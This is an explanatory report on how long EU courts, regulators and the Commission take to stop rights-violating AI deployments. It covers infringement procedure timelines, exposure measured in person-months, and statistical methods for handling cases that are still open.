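# Enforcement delay and the speed of AI deployment in the European Union

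## Who can stop an unlawful AI deployment in Europe

European law allows courts, regulators and the European Commission to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that violates people's rights. Most of them act only once the system is in use, and they work far more slowly than the people who decide to use it. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that lets the police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Pride marches. Lawmakers submitted the bill on a Monday and passed it the next day (Justin Spike, *Hungary passes anti-LGBTQ+ law banning Pride events*, Associated Press, 2025). When a national law breaks EU law, the Commission usually responds with an infringement procedure, which is legal action against the member state. The Commission's target times for its own decisions in such a case add up to as much as six and a half years, according to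 the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024). Many cases end much sooner. Three quarters of those that the Commission opened and closed between 2012 and 2023 went no further than its first formal letter.

Enforcement delay is the time from the start of an unlawful practice to the day it actually stops. Its length depends first on who can order a stop and who has to ask for one.

### The institutions

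The European Union is a group of 27 states that make some of their laws jointly and mostly leave national authorities to apply them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation and checks whether member states follow it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, makes the final decision on what EU law means. It hears the Commission's cases against member states and answers questions on EU law that national courts send it during their own cases, a procedure called a preliminary reference.

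The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights. People can bring complaints there against states but not companies, and normally only after they have tried their national courts. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law.

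National courts and regulators do most of the everyday enforcement. Every member state has a data protection authority, and the AI Act adds market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can order them withdrawn. The quality of enforcement varies a good deal. *Putting the citizen at the centre of EU enforcement* (Drake and Bosangit, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, cites research that describes the result as an "enforcement patchwork". Some authorities lack money or expertise, some have other political priorities, and some have grown too close to the firms they supervise.

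### The laws

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights and has been binding since 2009. It protects private life, personal data, free assembly and equal treatment, among other rights, and its Article 47 gives people a right to an effective remedy before a court. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so anyone who invokes it against a national measure must first show that the measure is linked to an EU rule.

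The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how companies and most public bodies use personal data. An organisation needs a legal ground for using such data, and the conditions are stricter for biometric data that identify a person, such as a digital template of a face. A separate directive, not the GDPR, covers police work against crime. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets goals that each state has to write into its own law. People can invoke a directive in court against the state, but the Court of Justice has refused since the 1980s to let one private party rely on a directive against another, as Drake and Bosangit explain. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are all regulations, so claimants against companies do not face that obstacle.

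The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. The Commission itself supervises the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have the heaviest duties.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It mainly binds the developers of AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). It prohibits some practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces, without significant delay. A 2026 amendment bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026,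 as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet certain duties before offering them. This class includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the EU has postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. General-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules, and an AI Office inside the Commission supervises their developers.

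### What counts as a violation

A deployment is the real use of an AI system, by a company that offers it or by an authority that applies it to people. Calling a deployment rights-violating can mean that a court or competent regulator has found it unlawful, or only that a campaign group, an affected person or the Commission alleges this. The Commission's letters to a member state set out its own view and do not settle whether the deployment is unlawful.

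Any measurement of delay has to separate findings of unlawfulness from allegations. Once there is a finding, one can usually count back to the day the practice began. With only an allegation, one can measure just the wait for a ruling, and the ruling may be that the deployment was lawful. Some cases are harder to classify. A judge who suspends a system for the length of a trial has decided that the complaint is serious enough to act on, but not that it is right. A court may also overturn a regulator's finding on appeal years later.

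### The Commission against a state

If a government runs the deployment or has passed the law that permits it, the Commission can open an infringement procedure under Articles 258 and 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It first asks the state for an explanation in a letter of formal notice, then issues a reasoned opinion that sets out the breach and a deadline for ending it. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice.

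If the Commission wins a case against a member state, the Court declares that the state has broken EU law. As Drake and Bosangit point out, the Court has no jurisdiction to annul the national law or to award anything to the people affected. The state must comply, and if it doesn't, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum or a periodic penalty payment, which is due for each day or other period of non-compliance. The Court can also order interim measures, which bind the state while the case is running.

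Anyone may complain to the Commission, but nobody can make it act. The Court of Justice consistently rejects challenges to the Commission's choice of cases, and Drake and Bosangit think even a lawsuit by the European Parliament would probably fail. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission registered 42,954 complaints between 2012 and 2023 and pursued 4,621 of them, or about one in nine. It did not pursue most of the others because it could not establish a breach or had too little information, so the low share does not prove neglect.

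The Commission may also hold back for political reasons, but this is disputed. The political scientists Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone argue that it has sued governments less since 2004 to keep their support for its policy agenda, which they call the "politics of forbearance". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has rejected the charge, and the Commission attributes the decline to choosing cases more strategically and settling more of them out of court. The number of cases it sent to the Court fell from 69 in 2015 to 35 in 2022, then rose to 82 in 2023. Drake and Bosangit doubt that the decline had a single cause. They also find that the Commission publishes too little about its choices for outsiders to check them, so the forbearance argument is hard to prove or dismiss.

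### A regulator against a company

The usual way to stop a company is through a regulator. A data protection authority can start an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. The GDPR obliges it to handle the complaints it receives, a duty with no real counterpart in the infringement procedure. The authority can order a company to change how it uses personal data, or ban the use temporarily or permanently. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads the case, and the other authorities concerned have to work through it.

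The Commission regulates the largest online platforms under the DSA and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. It investigates the company and issues the decision itself, whereas in infringement cases it must first win a court judgment. A company can challenge a regulator's decision in court and ask the judges to suspend it in the meantime. Data protection authorities can also give orders to public bodies, though some member states exempt those bodies from fines.

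### An individual in court

A person can go to a national court without waiting for the Commission or a regulator. The Court of Justice established this right, which the treaties do not spell out, in *Van Gend en Loos* in 1963, when it held that people may rely directly on EU rules that are clear, precise and unconditional. In some respects a national court can do more for a claimant than the Court of Justice can in an infringement case. It can refuse to apply a national law that conflicts with EU law, order an authority or a company to stop, suspend a practice until judgment, and award damages. Since the *Francovich* judgment of 1991, a claimant can also seek damages from the state for breaking EU law. If the meaning of an EU rule is in doubt, the national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, and its own case then waits for the answer.

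How long a court case takes depends heavily on the country. In 2023, a contested civil or commercial case took an estimated 120 days to resolve in Lithuania and 771 in Greece, according to figures that Drake and Bosangit take from the Commission's annual survey of national justice systems. Many people never sue because of the cost or because they don't know their rights. Drake and Bosangit also present a study of air passengers whose flights were cancelled by airlines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Few of the passengers knew their rights, many were reluctant to sue, and they tended to trust the airline or a national authority to put things right. These passengers at least knew that their flights had been cancelled, whereas someone whose face a police camera has matched against a database, or whose job application a program has marked down, may never find out. Campaign groups that look for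 such systems and have the money to sue are therefore important to enforcement through the courts.

The routes can also obstruct one another. The Commission regularly tells complainants to try a national authority or court instead, and it has said that it will not pursue an infringement case while a preliminary reference on the same issue is pending. One person's lawsuit in a national court can therefore delay the Commission's action against the government.

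### Control before and after deployment

This enforcement is mainly ex post, meaning that investigations, orders, fines or damages come after a system is in use. An ex ante rule is a duty that must be met before the system is put into use, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers first assess and document a high-risk system. Ex ante rules still depend partly on ex post enforcement. For most high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself and no authority approves the product in advance, so a regulator can act on a skipped or poor assessment only afterwards. Prohibitions also depend on ex post enforcement. A banned practice is illegal from its first day, but someone still has to notice it and act.

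David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This is partly because of lock-in, where other economic and technical systems come to depend on a technology until changing it is difficult or impossible (Andrew Askland, introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, 2011).

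Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. He wanted people to make decisions they could later correct, rather than rely on better forecasts. That meant keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and preventing a technology from becoming entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one of a few very large units. By that reasoning, a police force that tries out a system in one district, with a fixed end date, runs a smaller risk than one that buys it for the whole country.

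The dilemma applies only in part to unlawful AI deployments, because it depends on harm being hard to foresee. Facial recognition at a protest march identifies the people marching, and no trial period is needed to learn that. The case for waiting to see is much stronger for a hiring program that marks down one group of applicants, since its effects may show only after thousands of decisions.

The "pacing problem" is that technology speeds up while the law does not. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, described it in a 2011 book chapter. He contrasted the exponential growth of computing power and DNA sequencing with legislatures, agencies and courts that, on his evidence, had become slower in recent decades. He wrote that the legal framework rested on "a static rather than a dynamic view of society and technology". In one of his examples, the US Congress tied clean-air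 requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep that standard up to date. Marchant's proposals include faster rule-making, specialised courts, compulsory periodic reviews, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date.

His examples are largely American, and they mostly concern outdated rules. Enforcement can be delayed even when a rule is current and clear, because somebody still has to investigate, hear the other side and decide. Hungary reverses the usual pattern, because its legislature acted quickly. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to describing enforcement delay. Writing about robots that run on AI, Liu defines governance lag as the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional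 response able to deal with its consequences. Under this definition, opening a formal regulatory review counts as a response, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Enforcement delay is a stricter measure because it lasts until the unlawful use stops, and a person whom an unlawful system scans every morning is still being scanned after a regulator opens a file.

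## How to measure enforcement delay against deployment speed

Enforcement delay is hard to measure because official records often don't show when a practice began or stopped. The Commission records when it sends a letter and closes a file, and courts record when they receive and decide a case. Published durations tend to use these dates because they are easy to find, even though people may have been subject to the practice long before the first date and long after the last.

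### Five dates

Five dates make it possible to compare an infringement case with a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation:

- **Start of the practice:** the first day on which anyone is subject to it. For a power created by a new law, this can be later than the day parliament passed the law.
- **First formal step:** the day the Commission sends a letter of formal notice, a regulator opens an investigation or a claimant files a lawsuit. A complaint to an authority does not count, because the authority may not act on it.
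- **First binding order:** the first interim measure, regulator's order or judgment that the company or state has to obey.
- **Final ruling:** the decision that nobody can appeal any more.
- **End of the practice in fact:** the last day on which anyone is subject to it.

Many cases lack some of these dates. For example, if a state changes its law after the Commission's first letter, there is no order or ruling.

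In the paper on robots, Liu divides the wait before the first formal step into two parts. "Observational lag" is the time it takes somebody to notice the deployment and its effects, and "institutional lag" is the time an institution then takes to respond. Unless the case file shows when the authority first learned of the practice, one can measure only their sum.

The measured delay can differ several-fold depending on which dates are used. In December 2012 the Commission received a complaint that France was breaking the EU directive on free movement for citizens and their families. Informal dialogue with the French government ended in January 2015 without a solution, and the Commission did not send a letter of formal notice until July 2019. France changed its rules in May 2021. The European Court of Auditors counts 10.1 years, from the complaint to the closing of the file, but the time from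 the formal notice to the rule change was less than two years.

| Counting from | Counting to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, December 2012 | File closed, early 2023 | 10.1 years |
| Complaint, December 2012 | New French rules, May 2021 | 8.4 years |
| Letter of formal notice, July 2019 | File closed, early 2023 | 3.5 years |
| Letter of formal notice, July 2019 | New French rules, May 2021 | 1.8 years |

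None of these is the full enforcement delay, because the breach began at some point before the complaint.

The political scientist Tobias Hofmann gives a more extreme example in *How long to compliance?* (2018). A fisheries case against France opened in 1984, and the Commission closed it in November 2006. The delay is about 22 years if measured from the opening, but only 16 months if measured from July 2005, when the Court of Justice ordered France to pay a penalty for still not complying.

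People can also disagree about when a practice has ended. According to *A causal loop?* (Falkner, 2018), the Commission once stopped demanding a penalty from Greece as soon as the authorities had closed an illegal landfill and found an interim replacement. In later landfill cases against Greece and Italy, it wanted the sites cleaned up as well. In an AI case, a police force might switch off a facial recognition system but keep the templates it made from people's faces. Switching off the system ends the unlawful practice if that practice is identifying passers-by, but if it includes holding their biometric data, it continues until the police delete the templates.

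### Exposure

Two practices can last equally long and affect very different numbers of people. Exposure takes account of both. If N(t) is the number of people subject to a practice at time t, and the practice stops at time T, exposure is the sum of N(t) over the whole period:

E = ∫₀ᵀ N(t) dt

The unit is the person-month. One person affected for 12 months and 12 people affected for one month both come to 12 person-months. Companies usually publish numbers of accounts, so one often has to count account-months for their products.

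Suppose an AI service breaks the law from its first day. It gains accounts at a steady rate until it reaches 10 million after 1.5 months, then stays at that level. The exposure is the area under a graph of its accounts over time.

After one month the service has about 6.67 million accounts. If an order stops it that day, the exposure is the area of a triangle, ½ × 1 × 6.67, or about 3.3 million account-months. If the order comes after 36 months, the exposure is about 352 million account-months: ½ × 1.5 × 10 = 7.5 million from the 1.5-month ramp, plus 345 million from the next 34.5 months at 10 million accounts. A delay 36 times as long therefore produces about 106 times the exposure.

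A slower service, which takes 36 months to reach the same 10 million accounts at an even rate, gives a different pattern.

| Service stops after | Exposure if it grows in 1.5 months | Exposure if it grows in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3 million account-months | 0.14 million |
| 3 months | 22.5 million | 1.25 million |
| 12 months | 112.5 million | 20 million |
| 36 months | 352.5 million | 180 million |

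The relative difference in exposure between fast and slow growth is largest when the authorities act early. If they stop the services after one month, the fast one has 24 times the exposure of the slow one, but after 36 months it has only about twice as much. While a service adds accounts at a constant rate, exposure rises with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts exposure to a quarter. Once growth has stopped, each further month adds 10 million account-months. Slow compliance also adds exposure. If the order comes after one month and the company takes two more months to obey, the fast service's exposure is 22.5 million account-months instead of 3.3 million.

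Some real products grow this fast. On 8 September 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced the launch of Muse, a personal AI agent that can connect to its users' email and make purchases for them. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that about a month and a half later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. The example shows only how fast a product can grow. It does not imply that Muse violated any rules, and these users are outside the EU.

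The Muse figures also depend heavily on how a user is defined. The 10 million in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) are people who "used" the product, while CNA counts people who set up an account. Some weeks after the launch, just over 4 million people were using Muse in some way at least once a week, and just over 3 million were giving it at least one prompt, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. If only 4 million of the invented service's 10 million accounts were active throughout, its exposure over 36 months would fall from about 352 million to 141 million. The right number depends on the violation. For example, unlawfully storing data on everyone who signs up affects inactive users too.

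Exposure does not measure severity, so a month of unlawful advertising counts as much as a month of wrongly refused benefits. It also fits continuous practices better than single events. If police scanned 100,000 people at a four-hour march, the exposure would be only about 550 person-months, even though being identified can affect someone for years. For such events, counting the people identified is more useful.

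### Cases that have not ended

An average enforcement delay calculated only from closed cases will be too low, because long cases are more likely than short ones to still be open on any given day.

In a hypothetical set of five cases, three closed after 12, 24 and 36 months, and two are still open after 30 and 60 months. The closed cases took 24 months on average, but both open cases have already lasted longer.

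Statisticians usually handle cases that are still open with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each one for as long as it has been observed. For each length of time at which a case closed, they take all the cases known to have lasted at least that long and calculate the share that stayed open. They then multiply that share by the result of the previous step.

| Month | Cases still under observation | What happens | Estimated share still open |
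|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | One closes | 4/5 = 80% |
| 24 | 4 | One closes | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 | 3 | Observation of an open case ends | 60% |
| 36 | 2 | One closes | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 60 | 1 | Observation of an open case ends | 30% |

The median is the first point at which the estimated share of cases still open is half or less, which is 36 months here. The closed cases alone have a mean and a median of 24 months, so the gap does not come from comparing a median with a mean.

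The estimate is very rough because it uses only five cases. It also assumes that cases that leave observation would have closed at the same rate as those that remain. That is reasonable if the researcher stopped collecting data on a certain day, but doubtful if the Commission gave up on a stubborn government. The European Court of Auditors notes that the Commission may close a case even if the state has ended only part of the breach, or none of it. A researcher who treats such a closure as the end of the practice will underestimate the delay.

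Leaving out open cases can make the average delay look much shorter than it is. By the end of 2023 the Court of Justice had imposed financial sanctions on member states in 47 cases, according to the auditors. In 31 of these the state changed its law, on average 1.3 years later. The other 16 cases were still open. In 13 of them the state had been paying for more than three years, and in six of those for more than eight. Counting these six cases at eight years, the other seven at three and the remaining three at zero gives an average of 2.3 years for all 47, and the final average must be higher because these are minimum values.

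### Which cases enter the data

The number of infringement cases falls at every stage of the procedure. *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments* (Börzel, Hofmann and Panke, 2009) reports 5,285 reasoned opinions, 1,646 referrals to the Court, 808 rulings and 115 second referrals of states that had not obeyed a ruling, for the 12 oldest member states between 1978 and 1999. Falkner estimates from the 2016 figures that about one in 35 letters of formal notice leads to a judgment. She treats this as a rough guide because the 2016 judgments concern letters from earlier years.

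Governments tend to settle the easy cases. Those that reach a judgment are mostly ones in which the government resisted or could not comply, so a study of judgments alone exaggerates how long an ordinary case lasts. It also exaggerates how often the Commission is right. Toshkov (2013) reports in *Games of Compliance* that the Court decides in the Commission's favour in nearly 90 per cent of cases, and Börzel and colleagues put the share at 19 out of 20 for the period they studied. But the Commission chooses which cases to bring and can drop the weak ones, so these rates do not apply to allegations that no court has examined.

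Other gaps make delay look shorter than it is. A breach that no authority pursues has no first formal step, so its delay is never measured. Such breaches may be common. Falkner cites an earlier study of six social policy directives in 15 member states, in which governments had written only 11 per cent of the rules into national law correctly and on time. Some cases also run for years without a judgment. IKEA and Decathlon complained about the Commission's handling of a case on German planning laws for shops that began with a 2008 complaint. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, found in a preliminary assessment that the Commission had spent more than thirteen years on the initial administrative stages.

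The mix of cases also changes over time. By Falkner's count, the Court gave an average of 127 infringement judgments a year between 2005 and 2009, but only 31 a year in 2015 and 2016. Andreas Hofmann, another political scientist, notes that the number has returned to the level of the 1980s, when the EU was much smaller. If the Commission now sues only over the hardest cases, the average court case will take longer even if everyone works as fast as before.

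Averages by year of closure also make an authority look slower when it clears out old files. The European Court of Auditors found that in 2023 the Commission closed many long-stalled complaints, which alone added half a year to that year's average handling time. These averages can also make an authority look too fast in the first years of the data. The auditors' figures start in 2012, and if they had used only complaints registered from that year on, every complaint closed in 2012 would have been less than a year old, so they included complaints going back to 2008. Grouping cases by the year they opened avoids both problems, but many recent cases will be unfinished, so this again requires a method such as Kaplan–Meier.

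### Why a practice ended

A complete set of dates does not prove that enforcement ended the practice. A new government may repeal a law for its own reasons, or a company may withdraw a product because it sells badly. France changed its free-movement rules 22 months after the letter of formal notice, but the dates alone do not prove that the letter caused the change.

Enforcement delay is harder to measure for AI products because developers replace them so often. By the time a court rules on a model, the company may have retired it and moved its users to a successor that does the same thing. The researcher then has to decide whether the practice ended or continued under a new name, and if the study measures the effect on users, it continued.

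A study can also give enforcement too little credit. If a company drops a feature because it expects an order, the regulator never issues one, and a study of orders will miss the case. To test whether an order caused a change, researchers can compare a country where a regulator acted with one where the same product was on sale and no regulator acted. If the practice stopped in both at the same time, the order may not have been the cause. But a company may also obey one country's order across the whole EU, so even this comparison needs evidence of why the company acted.

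### Research on time to compliance

Political scientists have studied why some infringement cases last longer than others, though not for AI in particular. In *How long to compliance?*, Tobias Hofmann used data on infringement cases to examine three outcomes: whether a state complied before its case reached the Court, how long it took to comply after formal proceedings began, and how many stages the case went through. Hofmann ran the models with and without controls for the Commission department in charge, the member state and the year proceedings began. The results support the argument that governments hold out longest when influential interest groups profit from the breach, because letting it continue wins the government political support.

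Hofmann counts time only from the start of formal proceedings. In one French case the study mentions, the Commission had been in contact with the government since the mid-1980s but did not open proceedings until July 1994.

Hofmann's earlier study with Börzel and Panke measures time to closure from an even later point, the reasoned opinion. It covers 4,377 cases, observed for an average of about 1.8 years each. Some closed within ten days, while the longest, against Belgium, took 17.9 years. National averages ranged from 1.1 years for Portugal to 2.1 for Italy.

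To explain these differences, Börzel and colleagues used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which open cases close. Like the Kaplan–Meier method, it can include unfinished cases up to the last day of observation. In the simplest version, the only detectable effect was that cases lasted longer in countries where more political bodies could block a decision, and even this result was statistically weak. Cases also lasted longer in states with more voting power in the EU's Council of Ministers, and ended sooner in states with more efficient bureaucracies, but only in a version of the model that let voting power and bureaucratic efficiency interact.

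Falkner read all 32 judgments that the Court had given by the end of 2016 against states accused of ignoring an earlier judgment. In 22 of them, the government appeared to be saving money or pleasing voters. Five mainly involved regional or other bodies that the government did not fully control, three a deep conflict with national policy, and two a plausible disagreement about the law. Falkner cautions that court documents cannot prove a government's motives. Her findings fit Hofmann's, although hers come from the most stubborn cases.

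Panke (2007) argues that states settle faster after a referral if their lawyers and the EU's use the same method to interpret the disputed rule, and that a judgment alone is not enough to make a resistant state comply. Spilker (2012), in *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings*, applied a Cox model to 96 World Trade Organization cases and argues that the time to compliance depends on the complexity of the dispute in combination with the domestic industry concerned.

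These findings apply only partly to AI. The Commission attributes the longest sanctions cases partly to breaches that take years to repair, especially where a state has to build infrastructure. An operator can switch off most software in a day, so if an unlawful AI system keeps running after a ruling, unwillingness is a more likely explanation than lack of time. The system's legal basis also matters. Stiansen's study of European Court of Human Rights judgments found that states tend to comply later when they have to change legislation, but are no more likely to defy the court in the long run. A police chief who introduced facial recognition by internal decision can withdraw it the same way, but a power written into law may remain in force until parliament votes again.

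## How long an infringement procedure takes, step by step

The Commission opened 9,051 infringement cases against member states between 2012 and 2023, and had closed 7,653 of them by the end of 2023. The European Court of Auditors grouped the closed cases by the last step they reached and calculated how long the cases in each group took.

| Last step before the case closed | Cases closed | Average time to closure |
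|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 5,645 | 1.2 years |
| Reasoned opinion | 1,743 | 2.3 years |
| First referral to the Court | 165 | 2.5 years |
| First judgment | 87 | 4.7 years |
| New letter of formal notice after the judgment | 13 | 6 years |

Closed cases took about a year and a half on average. A new case could easily take longer, because this average excludes the 1,398 cases still open. None of the cases had yet closed after a second referral or a second judgment, the last two steps. The times also exclude the period before the first letter, which in some cases was longer than the formal procedure.

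### The complaint

Anyone can send the Commission a complaint on a standard form. The responsible department, called a directorate-general, has 15 working days to acknowledge it. Within a year, the Commission should normally either close the complaint or send the state a letter of formal notice. Before closing a complaint, the department explains why to the complainant, who has four weeks to respond.

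Between 2012 and 2023 the departments missed the one-year target for 38 per cent of complaints. In 2023 they missed it for 48 per cent, and the average wait reached 1.7 years, partly because they were clearing old files. The digital department, which is responsible for the AI Act, was the slowest over the whole period, averaging two years. The justice department, which covers data protection, handled ten times as many complaints and averaged 1.2 years. In an internal review, the departments called the one-year target unrealistic and said that plainly unfounded complaints took up time they needed for other work.

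Few complaints lead to a formal case. The number of complaints the Commission pursued in any form was equivalent to 27 per cent of those it registered in 2012 and 5 per cent in 2023. From 2012 to 2023, complaints led to 572 infringement cases, and some other complaints contributed to cases that were already open.

The Commission usually pursues complaints about national laws that misstate a directive, and about authorities that systematically misapply EU law. It usually leaves aside complaints about a single wrong decision unless something suggests a general practice. A complaint about a national law that permits unlawful facial recognition is therefore more likely to be pursued than one about a single police station that misused it. But the auditors found that the Commission had no guidelines on what counts as a "systemic failure" to comply with EU law.

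The auditors also followed 13 complaints in detail. Twelve led to a letter of formal notice, after a median wait of about 1.9 years. The auditors chose these cases by hand, so the median may not be typical. The fastest case concerned limousine owners in Cyprus who could not register their cars for public use. The Commission sent its letter within a year, and Cyprus changed its law a year after that. The Commission told the complainant about every step in only two of the 13 cases.

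The Commission can also act without a complaint, for example after press reports, questions from members of the European Parliament or petitions to the Parliament. If the rule is in a directive, the department also compares each state's implementing law with it. The target for this check is 24 months, but it took 25.8 months on average for laws that governments reported between 2017 and 2020. The GDPR and the AI Act apply directly, so there is no implementing law to compare, and the Commission has to learn of breaches in other ways.

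### The informal dialogue

Before opening a formal case, the department may try to settle the matter with the government through an informal exchange called EU Pilot. The Commission introduced EU Pilot in 2008 and used it routinely until 2017. Since then it has been meant only for cases where the department expects it to help. Each side has ten weeks to answer the other, and since August 2020 the Commission has aimed to finish the exchange within nine months.

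The dialogues that closed in 2023 had lasted 28.4 months on average, down from a peak of 34.9 months in 2020 but about three times the 2012 average of 9 months. The Commission caused most of the delay. Governments took about nine weeks to answer, and its departments took 64 weeks to assess the answers. Assessment times grew even though the departments were opening far fewer dialogues than before 2017.

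The digital department was again the slowest over 2012–2023, taking 23 months although it handled only 147 dialogues. The environment department took 20 to 21 months and handled 1,221, while the transport department took 10.7 months and handled 913. The auditors found no correlation between workload and speed. The Commission attributed the differences to the reforms and investments that some cases require, to internal approval procedures, and to the translation of long annexes.

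The nine-month target has had little effect. Of the 896 dialogues that began after the Commission introduced it, 65 per cent ran over, by an average of 10.9 months. The guidelines do not specify when a department may extend a dialogue, or for how long.

Still, in 74 per cent of the dialogues that closed between 2012 and 2023, the state complied without a formal case. It is hard to tell whether a formal letter would have worked faster. Cases that ended at the letter of formal notice took only 1.2 years, but many were simple cases in which a government had missed a deadline.

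### The letter of formal notice and the reasoned opinion

If the department finds enough evidence, it drafts a decision, and the commissioners, who lead the Commission, decide whether to send a letter of formal notice. The Commission has what the auditors call "near absolute" discretion over whether to start a case, and it can close one at any step.

The state normally has two months to reply. The European Commission gave Belgium that long to answer a letter about its drinking water laws. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission may issue a reasoned opinion, but it has no fixed deadline for doing so. Austria replied to one letter four times without proposing a way to fix the problem, and the Commission still took 1.8 years to issue the reasoned opinion. In a transport case, Italy sent five replies between 2015 and 2019, and the Commission never issued a reasoned opinion. The Commission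 department responsible explained that the case was complex and that it was discussing a second issue from the complainant with Italy through EU Pilot.

The Commission's target for the next decision depends on the type of breach. If a state has failed to report the laws that implement a directive, the Commission aims to close the case or refer it to the Court within a year of the letter. It allows three years for other breaches, which would include most unlawful AI deployments by a state. The average time for these cases rose from 1.8 years in 2012 to 3.3 years in 2023, when 48 per cent missed the target. The auditors attribute part of the increase to the reduced use of EU Pilot, presumably because discussions that once came before the letter now come after it. The simpler failure-to-report cases took an average of 1.6 years in 2023, and 72 per cent missed their one-year target.

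In the procedure's defence, three quarters of the closed cases ended at the first letter, and only 3.5 per cent went as far as the Court. But 5,902 of the 9,051 cases were ones that the Commission opens by default when a state misses the deadline for reporting its implementing laws. A government can often end such a case by finishing a law it was already preparing. Separating these cases from the rest gives a less favourable picture:

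| Origin of the case | Opened | Closed | Share of closed cases that ended at the first letter | Share still open at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed reporting deadline | 5,902 | 5,433 | 77% | 8% |
| The Commission's own investigation | 2,577 | 1,771 | 66% | 31% |
| Complaint | 572 | 449 | 65% | 22% |

Even among the non-routine cases that closed, about two thirds closed at the first letter. This figure is less certain, because so many of these cases were still open. A government that has deliberately passed a controversial law is also less likely to give way at this step than one that is merely late.

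### The referral and the first judgment

The commissioners also decide whether to refer a state to the Court of Justice, where the Commission's Legal Service argues the case. The lawsuit begins only when the Commission files it with the Court. The Commission reported 71 referrals in 2025, according to Emanuele Bonini's *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases* (2026), but the Court registered only 49 new infringement actions that year. A government can still settle before the Commission files, and some cases may not reach the Court until the following year.

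The cases the Court closed in 2025 took an average of 16.7 months, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). Infringement cases take longer. They are direct actions, which begin at the Court instead of reaching it on appeal or as a question from a national court.

| Type of case | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct actions | 21.8 months | 23.5 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
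| Preliminary references | 16.7 months | 17.3 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Urgent preliminary references | 3.7 months | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

These durations come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The 20-month figure is a good estimate for infringement cases because they accounted for 42 of the 43 judgments in direct actions in 2025. It leaves out cases that the Commission withdrew before a ruling.

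The Court can decide a direct action faster under an expedited procedure, but it seldom does. Between 2021 and 2025 it completed such cases only in 2022, and they took 11.4 months on average. The number of pending direct actions rose from 69 at the end of 2021 to 101 at the end of 2025.

In 38 of the 42 infringement judgments in 2025, the Court found that the state had broken EU law. It dismissed the other four cases. For most types of breach, the first judgment carries no fine.

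### The second referral

If the state does not comply with the judgment, the Commission sends it a new letter of formal notice. The Commission can then refer the case back to the Court of Justice without issuing another reasoned opinion. It aims to close the case or make this second referral within 18 months of the judgment, but the Court requires it to give the state enough time to comply.

The auditors found some of the longest overruns at this step. It took an average of 10.7 months in 2012, 28.1 months in 2022 and 42.8 months in 2023, when 71 per cent of cases missed the target. The 2023 average is unusually high because the Commission was closing old cases, but the average was already ten months over the target in 2022.

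### Financial sanctions

At the second referral the Commission proposes a sanction, and the Court decides the amount. A lump sum penalises the state for the time it has already spent in breach, while a periodic penalty payment puts pressure on it to end the breach. The Commission calculates the daily penalty by multiplying four numbers:

Daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × ability to pay

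The Commission calculates the daily penalty it proposes by multiplying a base amount by factors for seriousness, duration, and the state's economic output and population. Seriousness ranges from 1 to 20 and duration from 1 to 3. In a case about a directive on high-speed internet networks, the Commission first proposed €680 × 9 × 1.8 × 4.96, or about €54,639 a day, for Belgium. The duration factor was 1.8 because the Commission counted 18 months at 0.1 a month. At that rate, the factor reaches its maximum after 30 months, and further delay doesn't raise the daily penalty.

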